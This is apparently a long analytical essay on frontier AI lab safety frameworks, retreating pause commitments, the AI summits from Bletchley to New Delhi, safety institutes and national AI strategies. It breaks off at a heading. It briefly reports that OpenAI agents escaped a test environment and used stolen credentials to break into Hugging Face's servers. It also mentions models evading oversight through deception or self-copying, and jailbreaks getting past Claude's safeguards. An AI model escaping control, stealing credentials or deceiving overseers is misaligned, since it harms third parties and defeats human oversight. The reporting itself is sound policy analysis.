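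In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to check OpenAI's o3 model for dangerous abilities, compared with six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI began testing before ChatGPT made the company famous. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. That is plausible, and a lab that releases models more often can reuse much of its earlier testing. But some dangers take time to find. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

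The latest dispute grew out of a security incident that OpenAI revealed in July 2026. A swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

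The three denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October. Chan (2026) reported both sides for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also wrote that former colleagues were now "afraid to speak" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026).

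*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. The company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It gave no details of the violations, so outsiders cannot tell whose account is right. Both could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work. In April 2024 OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, then on the Superalignment team, over a similar allegation. He said he had shared a safety document with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive.

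### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Meta and xAI published theirs in February 2025, the deadline companies had accepted at the Seoul summit, though xAI's was a draft.

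Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that might cause catastrophic damage. When a model reaches this threshold, Anthropic applies what it calls ASL-3 protections. Separate AI programs called classifiers screen conversations and block dangerous ones, though trusted users such as vaccine researchers can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays people to find ways around the classifiers and protects the model's weights from theft.

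Anthropic first applied these protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had reached the threshold, but could no longer rule it out. An early research version of the classifiers raised the cost of running a model by about 24%, though Anthropic later made them much cheaper. The protections are one of the clearer cases of a lab spending money to keep a commitment.

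Anthropic also revised its policy repeatedly. After a year it listed several small failures to follow the first version, including finishing a set of tests three days late. It concluded that it needed more flexibility and extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define tests for each new level of danger before building models at the level below. In May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, it narrowed its security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the relevant danger came mostly from large numbers of users, not from a few employees stealing a model. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it first had to meet it.

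### What the labs promise if a rival is careless

Labs also reserved the right to relax their safety commitments if a competitor took fewer precautions. In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic wrote that if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment, and its safeguards would have to remain more protective than the rival's.

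In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of safety measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In its 2025 framework, Meta defined danger by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a capability that rivals already offered might not count.

These clauses let a lab relax its safeguards when a rival does. Matching rivals makes sense in a coordination game, but the clauses could still weaken safety across the industry, because the least careful lab can set the standard for all of them. Each lab also has to judge its rivals' safeguards from outside, and it has a commercial interest in finding them inadequate.

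### Anthropic's promise to pause

Besides safeguards, Anthropic's first policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The commitment had an exception in case rivals were careless, but by default Anthropic would stop.

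Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, reversed the default. It separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the most demanding safeguards are among the recommendations. "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally," Anthropic wrote, arguing that if one lab paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In a statement to Business Insider, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

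Two promises to delay remain, both for models that cross the threshold for automated AI research described below.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it loses its significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

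Neither promise applies if one careless rival is close behind, which is when a race is most dangerous. The second promise is still the closest Anthropic's policy comes to offering coordination, because in it Anthropic tells competitors what it will do if they are careful. But the promise requires strong evidence about all of them. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances.

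Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while others continued, had not yet arisen; but it was getting closer. On 10 February, two weeks before the new policy took effect, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult".

Critics objected that people had relied on the old promise. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and asked why any other lab would make a promise that Anthropic could not. Anthropic could reply that an honest account of its plans was worth more than a promise it would probably have broken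 under pressure. That is a fair defence of the new policy, but it implies that outsiders should not have trusted the old one.

One threshold in Anthropic's current policy is a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, so effective scale grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold in a year, which normally takes two years. In July 2026, Anthropic specified that the threshold is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes.

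On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its share sale that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026) noted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this decision on what it expected from future models. In a document dated the day before, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to strengthen its safeguards or stop if a model reached the equivalent threshold. Under the current policy, it must get an outside review of any risk report on such models that it significantly redacts, but it must delay only if one of the two conditions applies.

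### Comparing the labs

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades companies. The panel uses public documents and the companies' answers to a survey.

| Lab | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C | C |
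| Meta | F | D | Passed, 4th of 9 |
| xAI | D− | D | F |

Most grades in the AI Safety Index improved in 2025 and then stalled. In July 2026 Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek, the French company Mistral and xAI failed. In December 2025, companies did worst on what the index calls existential safety, meaning plans to control the very powerful systems they hope to build. Fortune (2025) reported that every company got a D or an F in that category.

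The grades partly measure openness. Only five of the eight companies answered the December 2025 survey, and a company that keeps good security practices secret may score worse than one that describes mediocre ones. The criteria also changed between editions, so small changes in a grade mean little. The July reviewers rated OpenAI best at risk assessment because it tested for more dangers and worked with more outside testers. OpenAI may therefore have improved its testing overall while giving testers less time with particular models.

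The order of the labs is more convincing, because other evidence supports it. xAI, which had two or three safety staff by Olson's count, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised this. Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 weeks before publishing a safety report, although its safety team was many times larger than xAI's. Meta published the weights of its main models for years, and a company cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

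Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), also reports that all four once banned military uses of their models but reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

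### Attempts at joint action

The White House secured the first joint commitments. On 21 July 2023, four months after the pause letter, seven companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta accepted eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple became the sixteenth in 2024. The companies' promises included testing models before release, protecting model weights, sharing information about dangers and helping people identify AI-generated content. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

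The promises required little change from the companies at first. The July version applied only to models more powerful than the industry frontier, so it did not cover the products they were already selling. Some companies were already doing much of what they promised, such as hiring outsiders to attack their models before release. No one had the power to check compliance or punish a company that ignored its promises.

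*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have good reason not to describe their security in public, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. But rivals and voters could not tell whether it had kept its word, and coordination depends on their being able to tell.

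On 26 July 2023, five days after the first commitments, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared standards. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In October 2023, the Forum and philanthropic partners announced a research fund of more than $10 million. For comparison, the four largest technology companies' capital expenditure that year was $155 billion. In March 2025, the Forum's members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities.

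Sharing this information is real cooperation, since a company may reveal a weakness to its competitors. It also benefits every member, because a publicised disaster at one lab would hurt them all. Neither the forum nor the White House commitments limited how fast companies trained or released models, so this coordination barely affected their competitive positions.

### Attention and competition

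Public attention probably helped create much of this safety work. No lab had a public framework with thresholds in 2022. The first appeared within ten months of ChatGPT's release, after the two open letters and in the same summer as the White House commitments. Most of the pressure came from governments and experts, though ChatGPT gave governments a reason to act. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the frameworks served as a basis for later laws in California, New York and the European Union.

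But OpenAI and DeepMind already had alignment researchers before ChatGPT, and former OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic in 2021 largely because of concerns about safety. As models improved, the labs also had reasons other than public attention to test for dangerous abilities. For example, a threshold for help with biological weapons has little use until a model might come close to it.

There is direct evidence that competition weakened this work. Anthropic said it abandoned the unconditional pause because of competition. In the summer of 2022, it had finished training a version of Claude but held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. It released Claude in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI's treatment of the Superalignment team is less certain evidence, because the company never explained what it did with the promised compute.

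Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also raise standards. He wrote that when recruits chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he told them to inform the companies they had turned down, and that rivals then became much more interested in the practice. The spread of safety frameworks after September 2023 fits his account, although governments were also asking for them. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also draws others into a faster race by trying to lead it, and that its own standards are still too low. Labs appear to have copied both the frameworks and the exceptions to them.

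Public attention did little to protect the promises that could slow a lab down. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team and Anthropic dropped its default of pausing while about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. Few voters could have followed a change in the wording of a safety framework, so such a change is a good example of Culpepper's quiet politics. The commitments that survived, such as publishing reports and running tests, are mostly ones that a lab can keep without falling behind.

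Anthropic's conduct at the end of 2026 is a partial exception. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay in January. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. If Olson's estimate is about right, those 100 or more alone equal over a quarter of the safety staff the four labs had in March, though they include security staff whom Olson may not have counted.

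These steps followed months of publicity about escaped agents and a call by lab leaders for a slowdown, but they also came three weeks after Anthropic disclosed that it had reached its own threshold. Either could explain them. Amodei called the delay proactive and denied that any incident had triggered it. The six-week delay is short, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when trading opened, so investors did not treat it as a serious loss. Moving experienced engineers off model-building is probably the larger sacrifice, because it will slow the company's progress for as long as they stay away.

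## The AI summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first of four AI summits at Bletchley Park. At the second, in Seoul, companies accepted a deadline for publishing safety frameworks. France and India hosted the next two. Governments faced no penalty for ignoring any of the declarations, so the best evidence of the summits' influence is what governments and companies did afterwards.

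| | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2023 | May 2024 | February 2025 | February 2026 |
| Name | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Main aim | Safe development of frontier AI | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | AI in the public interest, and European investment | Wider access to AI and more use of it |
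| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency |
| United States | Signed | Signed both texts | Refused | Signed |
| China | Signed | Signed neither text | Signed | Signed |
| Main promise | Study the risks together | Link safety institutes and define severe risks | Widen access and start a UN panel and dialogue | Support voluntary projects |
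| Binding | No | No | No | No |
| What followed | Safety institutes and a scientific report | Company frameworks and a network of institutes | UN panel and dialogue | Mostly voluntary projects and investment plans |

### From safety to impact

Britain convened the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI (UK government, *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*, 2023). In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and losing control of systems that did not do what people intended. They promised to build shared evidence about these dangers and to develop their own policies, "collaborating as appropriate".

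China signed that declaration but did not join the smaller group that discussed testing models on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the group's participants as ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The same ten countries and the EU, again without China, signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later.

In Seoul, governments gave innovation and inclusivity the same status as safety, but ministers described the dangers more precisely than anyone had at Bletchley. Their statement, which appears in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), gives two examples of severe risk. A model might help terrorists or other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying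 itself without permission. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that ministers would develop proposals before the Paris summit for the thresholds at which such risks would become severe.

The Paris statement contains no thresholds. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), governments praised Bletchley and Seoul for their work on safety but focused mostly on access, jobs, energy and the environment. The only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity". The French organisers also wanted more investment in European AI, according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025).

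In New Delhi, governments dropped the language of danger. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, never uses the words "safety" or "risk" but uses "voluntary" ten times. In it, governments mostly "take note" of voluntary projects, such as a collection of successful uses of AI and a platform for sharing tools that make systems more trustworthy. More countries signed than at any earlier summit, probably in part because they were agreeing to so little. The number of signatories, including international organisations, later reached 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

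In New Delhi, companies promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test those systems in more languages and cultures (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Both promises could be useful, but neither addresses the severe risks that ministers had defined in Seoul. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had discussed loss of control and child safety in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that governments left these subjects out of the official outcome.

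India did better at attracting investment. Its electronics minister expected more than $200 billion for AI and related technology within two years. Two Indian groups, Reliance and Adani, pledged $210 billion between them, but Reliance's pledge covers seven years and Adani's runs until 2035. If they spend evenly, they will invest only about $50 billion within the minister's two years.

### The refusals in Paris

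JD Vance, the American vice president, opened his Paris speech by saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, Shivaram (2025) reported for NPR. He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The Law Gazette noted that the United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign the declaration, though LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* mentioned reports that the US had objected to some of the wording.

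The Trump administration was apparently willing to sign a summit declaration as long as the text did not support global governance. In Paris, governments supported a UN scientific panel and a global dialogue on how to govern AI. The New Delhi text, which the United States signed, mentions neither. At that summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected centralised international oversight and encouraged other countries to build on American technology.

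Britain gave a different reason for not signing. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes a government spokesperson who wanted more "practical clarity on global governance" and more attention to national security. Five months later a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated this explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. The government denied that it was following Washington.

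Britain's explanation for refusing to sign the Paris declaration fits its decision, three days after the summit, to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. But in 2026 Britain signed the New Delhi declaration, which had only one short paragraph on security and proposed no system of global governance. If the Paris declaration was too vague for Britain, the New Delhi one should have been too. A wish to stay close to the new American administration would explain both the refusal and the later signing, though there is no direct evidence that this was the government's motive. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work with American partners.

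Signing would have had few consequences for either country. EU governments had approved the Paris text as a non-binding instrument on 6 February, four days before the summit opened (Council of the European Union, *End of written procedure*, 2025). The law firm Pinsent Masons suggested that Britain may have refused more to send a signal to markets and trade partners than to make a major change of policy.

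### What companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the most specific promises from any of the summits. The signatories included all the leading American labs, Mistral in France, G42 in the United Arab Emirates, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu in China. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* called this a "historic first".

Each company promised to assess the risks of its most advanced models, decide what level of risk would be intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. It would assign responsibility for this work within the company and report its progress to outsiders. If a company could not reduce a model's risks enough, it would not develop or deploy the model, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Companies that had not published a safety framework would do so before the Paris summit.

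Keeping the promise to stop could be expensive, but each company chose its own thresholds and could change them later. No government could enforce the commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its default of pausing, which is hard to reconcile with the spirit of its Seoul commitments.

Four more companies had joined by the Paris summit, for a total of 20. METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025. The eight without one included Mistral, Samsung and all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so at most nine companies could have published because of it.

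Those nine are still the best evidence that a summit changed what companies did. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had shown little sign of writing such policies earlier, but all four published theirs within about a week of the Paris summit. The deadline probably mattered more than public opinion, because few people outside the field knew about it. Publishing a framework was much easier than obeying one that required a delay.

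### A shared scientific report

At Bletchley, governments asked Yoshua Bengio to lead a review of the evidence on advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. Thirty countries, including China and the United States, nominated advisers, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, followed by the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report describes what AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well safeguards work, but does not recommend policies.

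The report could help rivals coordinate, because they are more likely to limit a danger if they agree that it exists. In the two-player game described earlier, a worried country has no reason to hold back if its rival sees no danger. A review by experts whom both countries helped choose might bring their views closer together, though no one has shown that the report has done so.

The United States declined to back the second edition, which weakened the report on this point. The evidence was also changing too fast for a yearly edition, so Bengio's team published two shorter updates in late 2025.

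### Safety institutes and joint tests

The summits' most expensive legacy is the AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain gave its AI taskforce an initial £100 million in April 2023 and turned it into the first institute that November. The United States announced its own during the Bletchley summit, and Congress provided up to $10 million for its first year. Canada promised 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. These sums were small compared with big technology companies' capital spending, but governments previously had almost no one who could test a frontier model.

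In November 2024 Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States launched a network of institutes in San Francisco. China was not a member. The network's first joint exercise tested Llama 3.1, which Meta had already released, on general knowledge, several languages and its tendency to invent facts. Small differences in method changed the results. This was a useful finding because countries cannot enforce a shared limit if their tests disagree.

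Later exercises dealt more directly with harm. Testers from several countries gave two models thousands of prompts in ten languages and found that the safeguards were somewhat weaker in languages other than English. In July 2025 the network published tests of AI agents that covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks.

In 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. American testers found that publicly known tricks usually got past the safeguards built into Claude. But the labs had given access voluntarily, and neither institute could stop a release.

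The institutes' names changed along with the politics. Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name in February 2025. In June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick criticised the use of national security as a pretext for regulation. By the end of that year the network had also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

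Britain's institute continued testing after its name changed. In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham placed it under a taskforce that reported directly to him, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026). The government's November budget added £500 million for a package that included frontier AI testing and cyber defence. The announcement did not include the institute's share, so the total gives little indication of how much testing will grow.

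### Blocs and technology restrictions

A group of scholars, almost all from Chinese institutions, has offered another explanation for the weakness of international agreements. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) argued that export controls and technological blockades leave less room for cooperation, and that countries become less able and less willing to deal with shared dangers when they treat AI as a zero-sum contest. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, and the Beijing-based World Internet Conference published it.

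The timing only partly supports this argument. The United States tightened its chip controls two weeks before the Bletchley summit, and China signed the declaration anyway. But signing a non-binding declaration is weak evidence of trust. A country that expects its rival to use every advantage might sign a general warning and still refuse the foreign lab inspections that a real limit would require.

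The summits are better evidence of how states formed blocs. Britain and South Korea did not include China in the testing group or among the leaders who signed in Seoul, and the United States and its partners built the network of institutes without it. Western governments had security reasons for this, because sharing methods for testing dangerous capabilities can also reveal how to build them. Although China signed the declaration at the New Delhi summit, India used the sidelines of that summit to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that aims to secure chip supplies and counter Chinese AI.

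Zeng and colleagues proposed a system centred on the UN. This would include many countries that the smaller groups left out, but it would also suit China, which has more influence at the UN than in a network of American allies. To show the problem's urgency, they cited a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Those figures come from a monitor that relies on news reports, so part of the increase must reflect growing media attention to AI.

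### Plans for 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. It has chosen the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and expects to spend nearly six million francs, as La Télé reported in *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026). Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will be responsible for carrying out the government's goals. Those goals include both prosperity from AI and its reliable and responsible use, so Switzerland appears to be reviving some of the concerns that governments dropped in New Delhi.

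Separately from the summits, the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, as governments had promised in Paris. The panel has 40 members and will summarise evidence on non-military AI without prescribing policy. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against.

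Several thousand people from more than 170 countries attended the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke for about 40 countries that wanted businesses, researchers and campaigners to participate fully in the process. The UN's wide membership gives it a legitimacy that ten allies lack, but makes it less suited to reaching a quick agreement on the few labs that build frontier models, most of which are in a country that voted against the panel.

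Burnham has proposed starting with the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. In September 2026 he said Britain would use its 2027 presidency to seek a global AI agreement, presenting the country as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact and gave more detail. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles.

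- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. The principles would not forbid a lab from building such a system, and he has proposed no penalty for breaking them. Independent checks would demand the most of labs, which would have to give outsiders access that is now voluntary. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

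Leaders will not meet in Manchester until November 2027, as Barker (2026) noted in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* That is a long time given how often labs now release models. Britain also faces American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting.

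Britain could act sooner at home. In July 2025 Twycross wrote that the government was "clear in our ambition" to introduce AI legislation. By December 2026 it had decided to seek international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Seeking agreement first lets the government postpone a fight with the labs for another year, but a law would give Britain something concrete to offer other countries.

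### What the summits added

Supporters of the summits can fairly argue that informal meetings had to come before binding rules. At Bletchley, the United States and China signed their first joint warning about catastrophic harm from AI. Within three years, governments had a regular scientific review, institutes that could test models, and a set of company policies that legislators could turn into law. Even the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants binding agreements, told Nolan it was "a good sign" that companies made any commitments in New Delhi.

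Some of this would have happened without the summits. Britain funded its taskforce before it announced the Bletchley meeting, and the Biden administration was already preparing a large executive order on AI. The summits probably led other countries to create institutes sooner and helped the institutes work together. They had more influence on the scientific report and the nine later company frameworks.

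Sceptics have good reason to say that governments and labs gave up little at the summits. No government agreed at any of the four to slow AI development or accept foreign inspection, and no lab gave up a model because of a promise it made there. Commercial aims took up more of the agenda each time, and some policymakers compared the New Delhi summit to a trade fair. If the goal was to prepare for binding limits, governments were further from it in February 2026 than in Seoul, where they had at least planned to define thresholds.

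### Public pressure or government initiative

Public attention helped to start the AI summits. Shivaram reported that governments conceived them after the rise of tools like ChatGPT. But the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the first summit on 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement and two weeks after he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The timing suggests that experts and executives influenced the decision more than voters did.

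Governments moved safety down the agenda while public concern stayed high in the United States, so public concern cannot explain the change. Lundgren and Tallberg found a public preference for safety over innovation in six countries. All but South Africa signed the New Delhi declaration two months after the survey.

Changes in government and in the hosts' interests fit the record much better. France wanted investment, India wanted access to the technology, and Trump replaced a president who had supported the institutes. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) similarly found that states still decide the agenda and what gets agreed, even when companies and campaigners attend. It also found that governments usually describe AI's advance as inevitable. Officials who assume this are unlikely to discuss whether to slow it down.

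Burnham's return to AI safety followed the same pattern. He announced his first plan during the warnings of September 2026 and the second after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits. He had also just received a letter from the AI Security Institute about the growing risks. Britain had created the institute during the alarm of 2023, and three years later it could warn a different prime minister whether or not voters were thinking about AI.

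Governments' statements at the summits changed with their leaders' attention, which turned first to danger, then to money and, in Britain, back to danger. This supports the focus hypothesis for what governments said. They paid for the institutes but gave up very little else, as the talk hypothesis predicts.

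## National AI strategies and public money

National AI plans changed less than the summit declarations did, because most governments with an AI strategy were already pursuing growth and influence before ChatGPT appeared.

### How many strategies came before ChatGPT

A national AI strategy is a government's plan for developing and using AI in its country. Canada published the first in March 2017, and by late 2018 there were 18. CIFAR, the research organisation that runs Canada's strategy, noted in *Building an AI World* (2018) that governments had never before released plans for the same technology almost simultaneously. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists the countries that published strategies each year.

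| 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 24 | 14 | 14 | 6 | 8 |

Of these 75 countries, 67 had a strategy by the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release. A later paper, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026), counts 49 countries with strategies at the end of 2020, 68 at the end of 2022 and 95 at the end of 2025. Governments therefore adopted strategies at about the same rate in the three years after ChatGPT's release (9 a year) as in the two years before it (9.5 a year).

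ChatGPT may have kept the number of new national AI strategies from falling. New strategies seemed to be getting rarer in 2022, and by 2023 two thirds of developed economies already had one, compared with only 12% of the least developed countries, according to UN figures published by eTrade for all. With fewer rich countries left to adopt strategies, the decline might have continued, but emerging economies produced more than half of those adopted in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Some of these governments were probably responding to the new interest in AI, though technical assistance from abroad also helped them.

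*Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, found that studies of national AI strategies reveal much about governments' ambitions, but that more evidence is needed on how those strategies are implemented.

### Leadership, winning and sovereignty

Faveri and Bhasin read 74 English-language strategies, including updates, and recorded whether each contained particular goals, methods and principles.

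| What the strategy includes | Strategies, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

The goal of becoming a leader in AI appeared consistently in national strategies from 2017 to 2025, so ChatGPT did not introduce it. A separate analysis, *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025), found that 95% of strategies aimed for economic competitiveness and 90% for scientific leadership. Heads of state also used competitive language before ChatGPT's release. *RheFrameDetect* (2021), which describes software for finding race language in news articles, cites calls by Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping for faster action to gain an advantage in AI.

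These codes record whether a strategy includes a goal, not how often the government repeats it or how far it would go to achieve it. Kenya, in its 2025 strategy, aims to become Africa's leading AI hub, a much smaller ambition than global dominance. National security may also be rare because governments cover it in separate defence plans.

AI sovereignty, a state's ability to make its own decisions about the AI it develops and uses, has recently become more prominent. A country can pursue it without trying to overtake others. Stanford HAI describes it as an emerging central principle of national policy and links it to worries about relying on foreign suppliers.

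### The United States changes direction

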